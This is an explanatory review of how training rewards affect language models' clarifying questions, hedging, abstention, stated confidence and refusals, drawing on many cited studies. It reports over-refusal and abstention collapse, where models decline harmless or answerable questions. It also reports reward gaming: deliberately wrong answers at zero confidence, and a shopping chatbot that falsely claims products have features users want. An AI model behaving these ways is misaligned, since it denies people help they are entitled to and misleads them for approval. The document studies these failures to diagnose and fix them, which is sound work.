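Judges may use the same scale differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each judge's ratings of how much better an answer is by the usual spread of that judge's ratings. But if one judge happens to see only trivial differences and another sees several dangerous errors, this correction makes the first judge's small ratings look as important as the second's large ones.

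Measuring improvement in money is also a problem when judges have unequal incomes. A low-income student may gain the most from learning about the Pell Grant but have the least money to offer for that answer. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same in every comparison. Adjusting for each judge's spread only partly corrects for differences in what a dollar is worth to each judge.

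More detailed scales may need better ways of combining judges' reports. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about their social attitudes, on an 11-point scale. They used some participants' answers to predict the spread of answers among the others. With yes-or-no answers, a trained model had almost no advantage over simple averaging. But it needed 44% fewer people to reach the same accuracy with 5-point answers, and 54% fewer with 11-point answers. Simple averaging wastes some of the extra detail, at least for predicting how opinions vary.

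Judges in Whitfill and Slocum's study also stated what they would pay without actually paying it, and they valued answers to prompts from existing datasets rather than to their own questions. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments are not very different, but a judge who imagines having a passport problem may still value a warning differently from someone about to board a plane.

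Judges can also easily exaggerate hypothetical amounts. The warning's total benefit over 100 cases is 410 units, so a single judge who falsely reported an extra loss of 500 would make it look harmful. Developers could cap the amounts, but a cap of 10 units per report would shrink the warning's average value from +4.1 to +0.1, and a cap of 5 would make it −0.4. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets, which would require judges who assign more units to one improvement to assign fewer to another.

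Some judges may have no stable preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that people often form preferences on the spot, and may choose one option in a direct comparison but rate the other higher. In its analysis of two collections of human feedback, removing the least consistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

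Ghafouri and colleagues think preferences are more stable when one answer is clearly better, and less stable on questions of values. Ratings of how much better an answer is may therefore be most reliable for factual errors and least reliable for refusals, where judges weigh a user's needs against possible harm. Asking the same judge again later, or rewording the question, would help developers learn which ratings they can trust.

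A stable, honest report can still be wrong if the judge dislikes the behavior or can't see its benefit. If a judge finds warnings irritating and values each one 5 units lower as a result, their average value falls from +4.1 to −0.9. A judge who believes warnings help in 1 case out of 100, when they help in 10, will value each one at −0.49.

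## What changes when judges see what happened next?

A judge who underestimates how often a warning helps will undervalue it, whatever scale they use. Developers can correct such mistakes by continuing the conversation or simulating its consequences, then scoring the earlier reply by the result, so that a clarifying question gets credit for the answer it leads to.

How much seeing outcomes helps depends on when developers turn them into wins and losses. If judges see one outcome for each case and then pick a winner, the warning still wins only 10% of comparisons. If developers first average many possible outcomes for each case, the warning can win nearly all comparisons.

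### Checking the final answer for each user

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to short factual questions, using data in which several people had recorded the answers they would accept. They built their training comparisons as follows:

1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model plays several users, each of whom wants a different one of the accepted answers, and replies to each clarifying question.
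3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies immediately.
5. In each pair, the reply with the higher score wins, and a tie between a question and the direct answer goes to the direct answer. DPO then trains the model on these results.

In the football example, suppose six of ten simulated users mean soccer, the same share as among real users. The direct answer scores 0.6 on average and a good clarifying question scores 1, so the question wins. If each user had voted separately, with ties going to the direct answer, the question would have lost 6 to 4.

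However, the scores don't account for the delay. If 99 of 100 users meant soccer, the question would still win by 1 to 0.99, even though the delay reduces its value to each user to 0.8. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying the final score by a discount for every question, because otherwise a model could keep asking forever. A discount of 0.8 would lower the football question's score to its correct value of 0.8.

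Zhang and colleagues compared their labels with those of an existing reward model, which judged each clarifying question without seeing what followed. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the accepted answers it found.

| Starting model | Always answers directly | Always asks, judged on the question alone | Always asks, judged on the outcome | Chooses when to ask, judged on the outcome |
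|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

They put the gain from judging outcomes at 4% to 5%. They measured it in models that always ask, so it shows only that outcomes help a model choose a better question. For deciding whether to ask, they report a 3% improvement in accuracy over existing methods. With Llama 2, a separate classifier was better at identifying the questions that people had marked as ambiguous (59% compared with 54%), but it led to slightly worse final answers. Some ambiguous questions aren't worth clarifying, because the model would get the answer wrong anyway.

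Asking also raised Llama 2's score on questions with only one accepted answer, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. But the simulated users knew the answer they wanted, unlike most real people who ask factual questions. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, though the rest could still have given hints.

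### Rewarding a reply by the conversation it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this approach to writing, programming and mathematics. They had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a particular goal and continue the conversation for up to two more exchanges. They then scored the whole conversation:

reward = task success + interactivity − charge for length

An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A reply's reward is the average over three simulated continuations.

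In one of their examples, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply was a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked about the user's preferences first. An AI judge of helpfulness favored the program. A test of immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the other reply didn't contain one. When the reward included two further exchanges, the reply that asked questions scored much higher.

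The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with these rewards and compared it with the same model only instructed to ask questions. One trained version raised accuracy on hard math problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13%. Across the three kinds of task, it improved task performance by an average of 18.5% and interactivity by an average of 46.3%. The gain in interactivity is less informative because the training reward included interactivity.

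In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than users of the instructed model, which often asked needless questions. However, no group used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead. A separate document-writing experiment with simulated users compared the two kinds of training, and looking ahead gave better results.

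The trained model also asked more needless questions than the original. On a different set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Judging advice after the purchase

A confident false answer can please a user until they act on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the user can't. The user needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and talks to the chatbot before deciding what to buy.

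The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on judgments made at the end of the conversation and another on judgments made after the judge saw whether the purchase met the user's needs. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the users and the outcomes, and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers measured the user's actual benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

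When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgments, users' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one conversation about televisions, this chatbot falsely claimed that two of them had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained on later judgments correctly said that none did. The honest reply gives the user less of what they wanted to hear, as an abstention does compared with a false answer.

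The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so comparisons made then would have given developers no reason to choose the honest one. Training on the later judgments also seemed to improve honesty outside shopping. On a benchmark of false statements, where higher is better, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate judgments scored 0.43, and the version trained on later judgments scored 0.50.

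Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in who predicts the outcome. A judge who rates a conversation immediately has to predict what will happen, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. If a separate simulation supplies the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, exaggeration no longer helps. Liang and colleagues prove that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate.

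But the outcomes in the user study revealed only one kind of mistake. Buyers learned whether the product was suitable, but people who bought nothing wouldn't have found out if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Judges who see only the consequences of acting may therefore reward too much caution.

### How much should a useful question earn?

Two methods from 2026 directly reward clarifying questions as well as final answers. *When and What to Ask* describes building AskBench by removing details from ordinary test questions and listing what is missing. Before the last turn, the model earns 1.0 for a question that covers every missing detail and 0.8 for one that covers some of them. It loses 0.8 for a question that covers none and 2.0 for answering early. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and asking another question loses 2.

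A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way, raised its accuracy on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The share of its answers given after it had obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. But on a separate set of tasks, it responded directly to only 62.5% of the clear ones, down from 100%. The published percentages suggest there were only about eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop isn't surprising, because the training questions were built to lack information and the model lost points whenever it answered one early.

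The other method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply helps. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a fixed copy of the model to estimate the likelihood of the right answer with and without that reply. The reward is

0.3 × ln(likelihood with the reply / likelihood without it)

The reward for the question is 0.54 if the reply raises the likelihood from 10% to 60%, and 0 if the reply changes nothing. The researchers limit the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2, so this reward is at most 0.6. They also add 0.3 if the model asks when the request is ambiguous, and subtract 0.3 if it asks when the request is clear or fails to ask when it is ambiguous.

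The table compares the methods, leaving out what AskBench and CIGAsk pay for the final answer.

| Method | Useful question | Useless question | Answering immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer checked for each user | Beats the direct answer | Ties at best, so the direct answer wins | Loses only to a useful question |
| CollabLLM | Gain in task success + interactivity − length | Interactivity − length | Immediate task success + interactivity − length |
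| AskBench | 0.8 or 1.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| CIGAsk, ambiguous request | 0.3, plus up to 0.6 | About 0.3 | −0.3 |
| CIGAsk, clear request | −0.3, plus up to 0.6 | About −0.3 | 0 |

AskBench gives a useless question 1.2 points more than an immediate answer, and CIGAsk gives it about 0.6 more when the request is ambiguous. CollabLLM can also reward a useless question if the AI judge rates it as engaging. Checking the final answer for each user avoids this problem but doesn't penalize the delay.

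Li and colleagues tested the two parts of their reward separately on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. With both parts, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Without the bonus and penalty for ambiguity, those rates were only 17% and 4%. Without the reward for helpful replies, the model still asked on 76% of ambiguous questions, but the answers it gave after asking were worse. Only about 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, so at the full method's rates, about 60% of the model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

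Like RegretBench, these methods ignore how much harm a mistake would do, unless the measure of task success happens to include it.

### When the model can't use the reply

A good clarifying question does not improve the outcome if the model then gives the wrong answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (May 2026) reports on two small models trained to imitate good conversations from PACIFIC. Before training, the models almost always answered ambiguous questions directly. Afterward, Llama 3 8B asked for clarification on 68% of them and Qwen2.5 7B on 71%. But when they asked, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time, respectively.

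These figures probably understate how well the models used the replies. The simulated user gave a helpful reply only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, and otherwise replied "irrelevant", so some failures came from asking the wrong question. The models were also right on only 38% and 36% of the clear questions they answered directly, so part of the problem was that the financial questions were hard.

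Judges who see outcomes give such questions little credit, which is correct for the current model. However, the questions may become valuable once the model learns to use the replies. If developers label their comparisons only once, they would keep penalizing the questions even then. They could update the rewards by running new simulations during training, as Wu and colleagues did for some of their models.

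Zhang and colleagues used one model to ask questions and another to answer after the user replied. When they used a single model for both, Llama 3's F1 score fell from 36.5 to 34.6 and Llama 2's from 32.8 to 28.7.

### What simulations can miss

Simulated users tend to be more helpful than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 1% of messages from users simulated by GPT-4o were short, compared with 15% from people. Simulated users were also more polite and volunteered more details, such as order numbers, which made the assistant's work easier. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that developers who train assistants with simulated users still mostly use language models told to play a role.

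Instructions can make a simulated user only somewhat more realistic. Wu and colleagues told theirs to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes, but to provide any necessary details when the assistant asked. Li and colleagues used a simulated user that always knew exactly what it meant, and they acknowledge that their method hasn't been tested with noisier replies.

A simulation in which every user replies can make clarifying questions look too good. In the football example, asking is worth 0.8 if the user replies and nothing if they leave without an answer. The direct answer is worth 0.6, so asking is better on average only if more than 75% of users reply. The simulation would favor asking even if half of real users would leave.

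Delayed consequences are harder to simulate. A traveler may not discover that their passport is invalid until weeks after the conversation. Simulating two more exchanges would show the time the traveler spends on the warning, but not what would happen at the airport without it. Simulating the whole trip helps only if the simulator uses the correct entry rules. If it wrongly treats four months of remaining passport validity as enough, every simulated trip goes well and the warning looks useless. Liang and colleagues' proof that a chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating doesn't make the simulated outcomes correct. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

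Simulation also takes much more computing than judging a single reply. With three continuations of two exchanges each, comparing two replies takes up to 12 extra exchanges. Li and colleagues needed about 22 hours on eight high-end Nvidia processors to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method requires the right answer to every training question and a label showing whether the question is ambiguous. AskBench requires a list of missing details. This information is easier to get for a question about a financial table than for a request for personal advice.

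### Rare harms and lost sizes

Three simulations are too few to measure a rare benefit reliably. In the warning example, suppose the warning has a 10% chance of helping in each simulation. It then has a 73% chance of helping in none of the three and looking like a pure nuisance, so it wins only 27% of comparisons.

The table shows what happens if developers average the simulations for each case before choosing a winner. Both warnings help 10% of the time and lose 1 unit when they aren't needed, but only the one that saves 50 units when it helps is worth giving.

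| Simulations averaged per comparison | Win rate if the warning saves 50 units | Win rate if it saves 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% |
| 7 | 52% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 2% |

With enough simulations, the averages distinguish the good warning from the bad one because they include the size of every gain and loss. Rarer harms require many more simulations. If a warning saved 5,000 units in 1 of 1,000 cases, it would be worth about +4 units on average, but it would win only 0.3% of comparisons based on three simulations. It would need about 700 simulations per comparison to win half the time.

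These calculations assume that the simulator can't determine whether the model's answer is right and simulates both possibilities at realistic rates. If it could, the warning would fail in every simulation of 90 cases and help in every simulation of the other 10. Averaging more simulations of the same case would then leave the win rate at 10%.

Developers can avoid this by training on average rewards instead of on wins and losses. The warning's average reward over many cases is +4.1 whichever simulator they use, even with one simulation per case, although the estimate would be noisy. Preference labels don't record how much better one reply was than the other. In the data that Wu and colleagues generated for DPO, the chosen reply scored an average of 0.29 points more than the rejected one in programming, but only 0.07 more in document writing. DPO gave both kinds of pair the same weight. Liang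 and colleagues also reduced each comparison of outcomes to a choice between two conversations.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that such labels waste information, so they weight each training conversation by its reward instead. Their main method had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments and was among the top two in 10. On one set of science questions, it scored 80%, versus 64% for a version of DPO that used the same simulated conversations. These experiments support using the rewards directly, but they don't test clarifying questions. The simulated user followed a fixed script, asking the model to solve a problem, think harder and then give a final answer.

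That method can also erase differences in the size of gains and losses. Before training, it subtracts each prompt's average reward and divides by the spread of that prompt's rewards. If the warning makes an answer 1 unit worse on one prompt and 50 units better on another, the division makes the two differences equal. The 90 small losses then outweigh the 10 large gains, just as they do with labels. AskBench and CIGAsk use a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, which divides rewards in the same way.

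Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the division is harmless if a single model can do as well as possible on every prompt at once. No model can do that in the warning example, because the prompts don't show which cases are important. Dividing every reward by the same number, such as the spread across all prompts, would keep the large gains large relative to the small ones.

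## Can the behaviors be rewarded directly?

Developers can reward a behavior without using preference comparisons, as long as they can specify when it is right. This works best for stated confidence and abstention, because a program can check many factual answers. For refusals, developers have to define harm, and the reward is only as accurate as that definition. A badly set reward can also replace one bad habit with another.

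### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a model has to state how likely its answer is to be right. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between that confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected penalties are

stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

stating 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

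A model that stated 50% would lose 0.25. In general, if the answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Changing q doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest probability always gets the best expected score. The linear adjustment in PPO-C isn't proper, because it favors extreme answers.

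The Brier score has a loophole when developers use it alone. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, and its reward is

reward = result − (q − result)²

An honest model earns p − p(1 − p) on average, which equals p². When p is 70%, that is 0.49, compared with 0 for the deliberately wrong answer. Because p² rises with p, the model always earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right.

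The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs from each question, so the model often had to answer with information missing. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 math problems. The table compares the model trained with RLCR to the same model trained only to answer correctly.

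| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 53 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3% | 40 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 |
| Math, after math training | None | 56.1% | 39 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 26 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 |

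RLCR made the model's stated confidence much more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. The model also reasoned about its uncertainty before stating a number, but that explains little of the gain. Asking a model trained only for correctness to do the same lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to just 34.

For stated confidence, this comes close to the controlled evidence that was missing from Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, and it supports that argument. However, RLCR's error on unfamiliar tests is still large, at 21 points.

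An honest confidence score is useful because people with different stakes can apply their own thresholds to it. The traveler with the expiring passport should get a warning whenever the model is less than about 98% sure, while a trivia player may be happy with 50%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about testing a model at every threshold t, where a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, the RLCR reward is exactly twice its average score over all thresholds. Developers therefore don't need to record during training how much each mistake would matter. But at a threshold of 98%, even an average error of 3 points in the stated confidence could put many answers on the wrong side.

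### When wrong answers pay

If developers weight the Brier penalty too heavily, the reward can favor wrong answers over honest attempts. If they double the penalty, for example, an honest model with probability p of being right earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On a question it would get right 30% of the time, the model averages −0.12 by trying and 0 by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

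*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
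| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Under rewards with this loophole, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some users would prefer that to a guess with a 21% chance of being right, but the model also gave up on questions it could usually answer. The effect varied by subject. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems and barely changed it on another.

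### Rewarding "I don't know"

Many developers will want the model to decline instead of attaching a number to a doubtful answer. The simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this often leads to an "abstention trap." Reinforcement learning usually samples a group of responses to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores above average in these groups, so the model may stop trying before it has learned what it can answer.

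Their method, KARL, rewards abstention only if every attempt in the group is wrong. If any attempt is right, an abstention loses as much as a wrong answer. The first stage of training also uses a reward for correctness alone on part of the data, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
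|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed abstention reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL produces more right answers than the fixed reward but also more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 times what a right answer gains. The fixed reward would be better for the tenant asking about an appeal deadline, because a wrong answer there loses nine times what a right answer gains. KARL's rule also pushes the model to answer whenever one attempt in the group succeeds, even if the others fail.

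Other researchers adjust the reward in different ways. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards can reduce wrong answers without greatly harming performance, especially in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward according to how often the model could already answer each question, then corrects it if the model declines too often or too rarely. Before that correction, answering and declining break even when the model has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the stakes. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward using the other answers in the group, and this beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

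### Rising rewards can hide a collapse

A larger penalty for mistakes can make the model decline everything. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 15% chance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, answering everything earns −0.8 per question on average. Declining everything earns 0, and answering only the easy half earns 0.4. A model that starts out answering everything can therefore increase its reward by learning to decline everything, even though this makes it useless.

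In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) produced this collapse in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a separate set of 500 easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

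The collapse persists because the training signal fades. If the model answers with probability a, the signal from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a), so a model that answers once in 1,000 times gets a signal about 250 times weaker than one that answers half the time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model should reverse the collapse, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. In a single run with a larger model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model recovered.

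Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, as in RLCR. After training, developers apply a threshold to decide which answers to show. With this approach, the larger model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy.

He et al. instead let the user state a required accuracy in the prompt and train the model to decline to answer when it can't meet that accuracy. They reward it with the threshold scoring that Kalai et al. proposed for tests. An earlier attempt to train with that scoring failed because the model behaved almost the same at every threshold. He et al. attribute the failure to the way GRPO divides rewards by their spread. In a group of one wrong answer and three abstentions, the wrong answer gets −1.73 and each abstention gets +0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9.

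They removed the division and kept training stable by gradually scaling down the largest penalties. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The larger model did much worse on obscure facts, missing the target by an average of 37 percentage points. The reward encouraged declining, but the model couldn't always identify which questions it would get wrong.

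### Safe completions

For refusals, OpenAI changed what it rewards. Its earlier safety training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this made the response depend too much on how the request was worded. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a fireworks composition when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

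The new method scores each response by itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score measures how well the response follows a written policy, and a severe violation scores 0. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

In the address example, the full address might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Suggesting that the user ask a mutual friend might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The full address gets the lowest reward, even though users would vote for it every time.

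To isolate the effect of the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
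|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe completions therefore made answers more helpful without making them less safe. Results from an automated grader were similar on about 9,000 prompts, although safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests. The grader's scores are weaker evidence than the human votes because its helpfulness scale gives hard refusals the lowest mark and useful alternatives a higher one, so it partly measures what OpenAI had trained the model to do.

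The remaining failures also became less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, the automated grader rated 43% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, think models refuse too much because they avoid considering what a suspicious request might mean. Their method, SEAR, rewards a model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness instead.

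When the researchers applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They fixed this by applying one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer.

They tested safety by trying to jailbreak the model, and measured compliance as the share of suspicious-sounding but harmless prompts it didn't refuse. On a scale that combines the two, SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a matching model whose safety reward covered only the final answer. SEAR was also safer when attackers inserted harmful reasoning for it to continue. It scored 0.90 and 0.82 for safety on two sets of prompts, while the matching model scored 0.87 and 0.77.

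The combined score is hard to interpret. A model that resisted every attack but refused 15% of harmless prompts would score 0.928, almost the same as SEAR. The compliance measure also counts any answer that isn't a refusal, however poor. And because the method produces harmful reasoning by design, developers would have to keep that reasoning away from users.

### How a written rule can overrule the votes

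A written rule sets a policy for a whole class of cases. In the address example, whoever writes the rule can consider all 100 requests together, estimate that refusing is worth +4 units per request, and write that the model should not give out private addresses. A grader who applies the rule marks the refusal as right all 100 times, including the 99 times when the user meant no harm. A rule to mention doubt whenever a mistake would be serious and easy to check could favor the passport warning in the same way.

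Rewarding the behavior directly can work even if developers still collect comparisons. The warning wins all 100 comparisons if the grader picks the answer that follows the rule instead of the one that turned out better. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a preference for responses that both followed its policies and were more helpful. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, by contrast, doesn't compare pairs.

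Pairwise comparisons can also re-enter training through the helpfulness score. Half of SEAR's reward on harmless prompts came from a Skywork reward model. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork models often score an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged one, so a similar bias could enter SEAR's training.

OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior shows how much a rule's wording matters. The old version required models to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new version, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier. A model may now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but it must still refuse a user who states a clear intent to harm.

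To teach such rules, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the relevant policy along with each prompt and has it write an answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining answers without showing it the policy, so it learns to apply the rules from memory.

In the matched experiment, OpenAI changed the reward and the example answers along with the rule, so the experiment shows that these changes together affect behavior, but not how much the rule's wording contributed. It also tested rules about harm, not about hedging or clarifying questions. InstructGPT's excessive hedging is a hint that written instructions to judges can affect hedging too.

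### How to detect a bad reward

| Problem | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Habitual hedging | The model expresses doubt as often about right answers as about wrong ones |
| Stated confidence without knowledge | Calibration is good on familiar subjects but poor on new ones |
| Questions asked to collect reward | The model questions clear requests, and its final answers are no better than if it had answered immediately |
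| Over-refusal | The model declines harmless requests, or questions it answers correctly when forced |
| A rule based on mistaken costs | The model follows the rule, but people are worse off |

Measuring calibration error alone can fail to detect habitual hedging. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence for every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose another model gives 90% confidence for 60% of its answers and is right on 90% of those, then gives 40% confidence for the rest and is right on 40% of them. It is also right 70% of the time with no calibration error, but its average Brier penalty is 0.15 instead of 0.21.

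A model can also give an honest number for its confidence and still word its answer as if it were certain. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared how decisive a model's claims sounded with how consistently the model repeated them in 20 further answers. They found that methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy can make its wording reflect its own uncertainty less well. But their measure would give a perfect score to a model that firmly repeated the same false claim every time, so developers also need to check whether the claims are true.

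Mistaken rules are the hardest to detect, because a grader who applies the rule will repeat its author's mistake. If the author thinks 1 in 100 address requests is dangerous but the true figure is 1 in 1,000, each refusal makes people worse off by 0.5 units on average, yet the model still gets a perfect compliance score. Showing the answers to reviewers who haven't seen the policy, as OpenAI did, can reveal rules that seem too strict or too loose to outsiders. But those reviewers don't know how many requests are dangerous either, so developers also need evidence of what happened after the model answered or refused.
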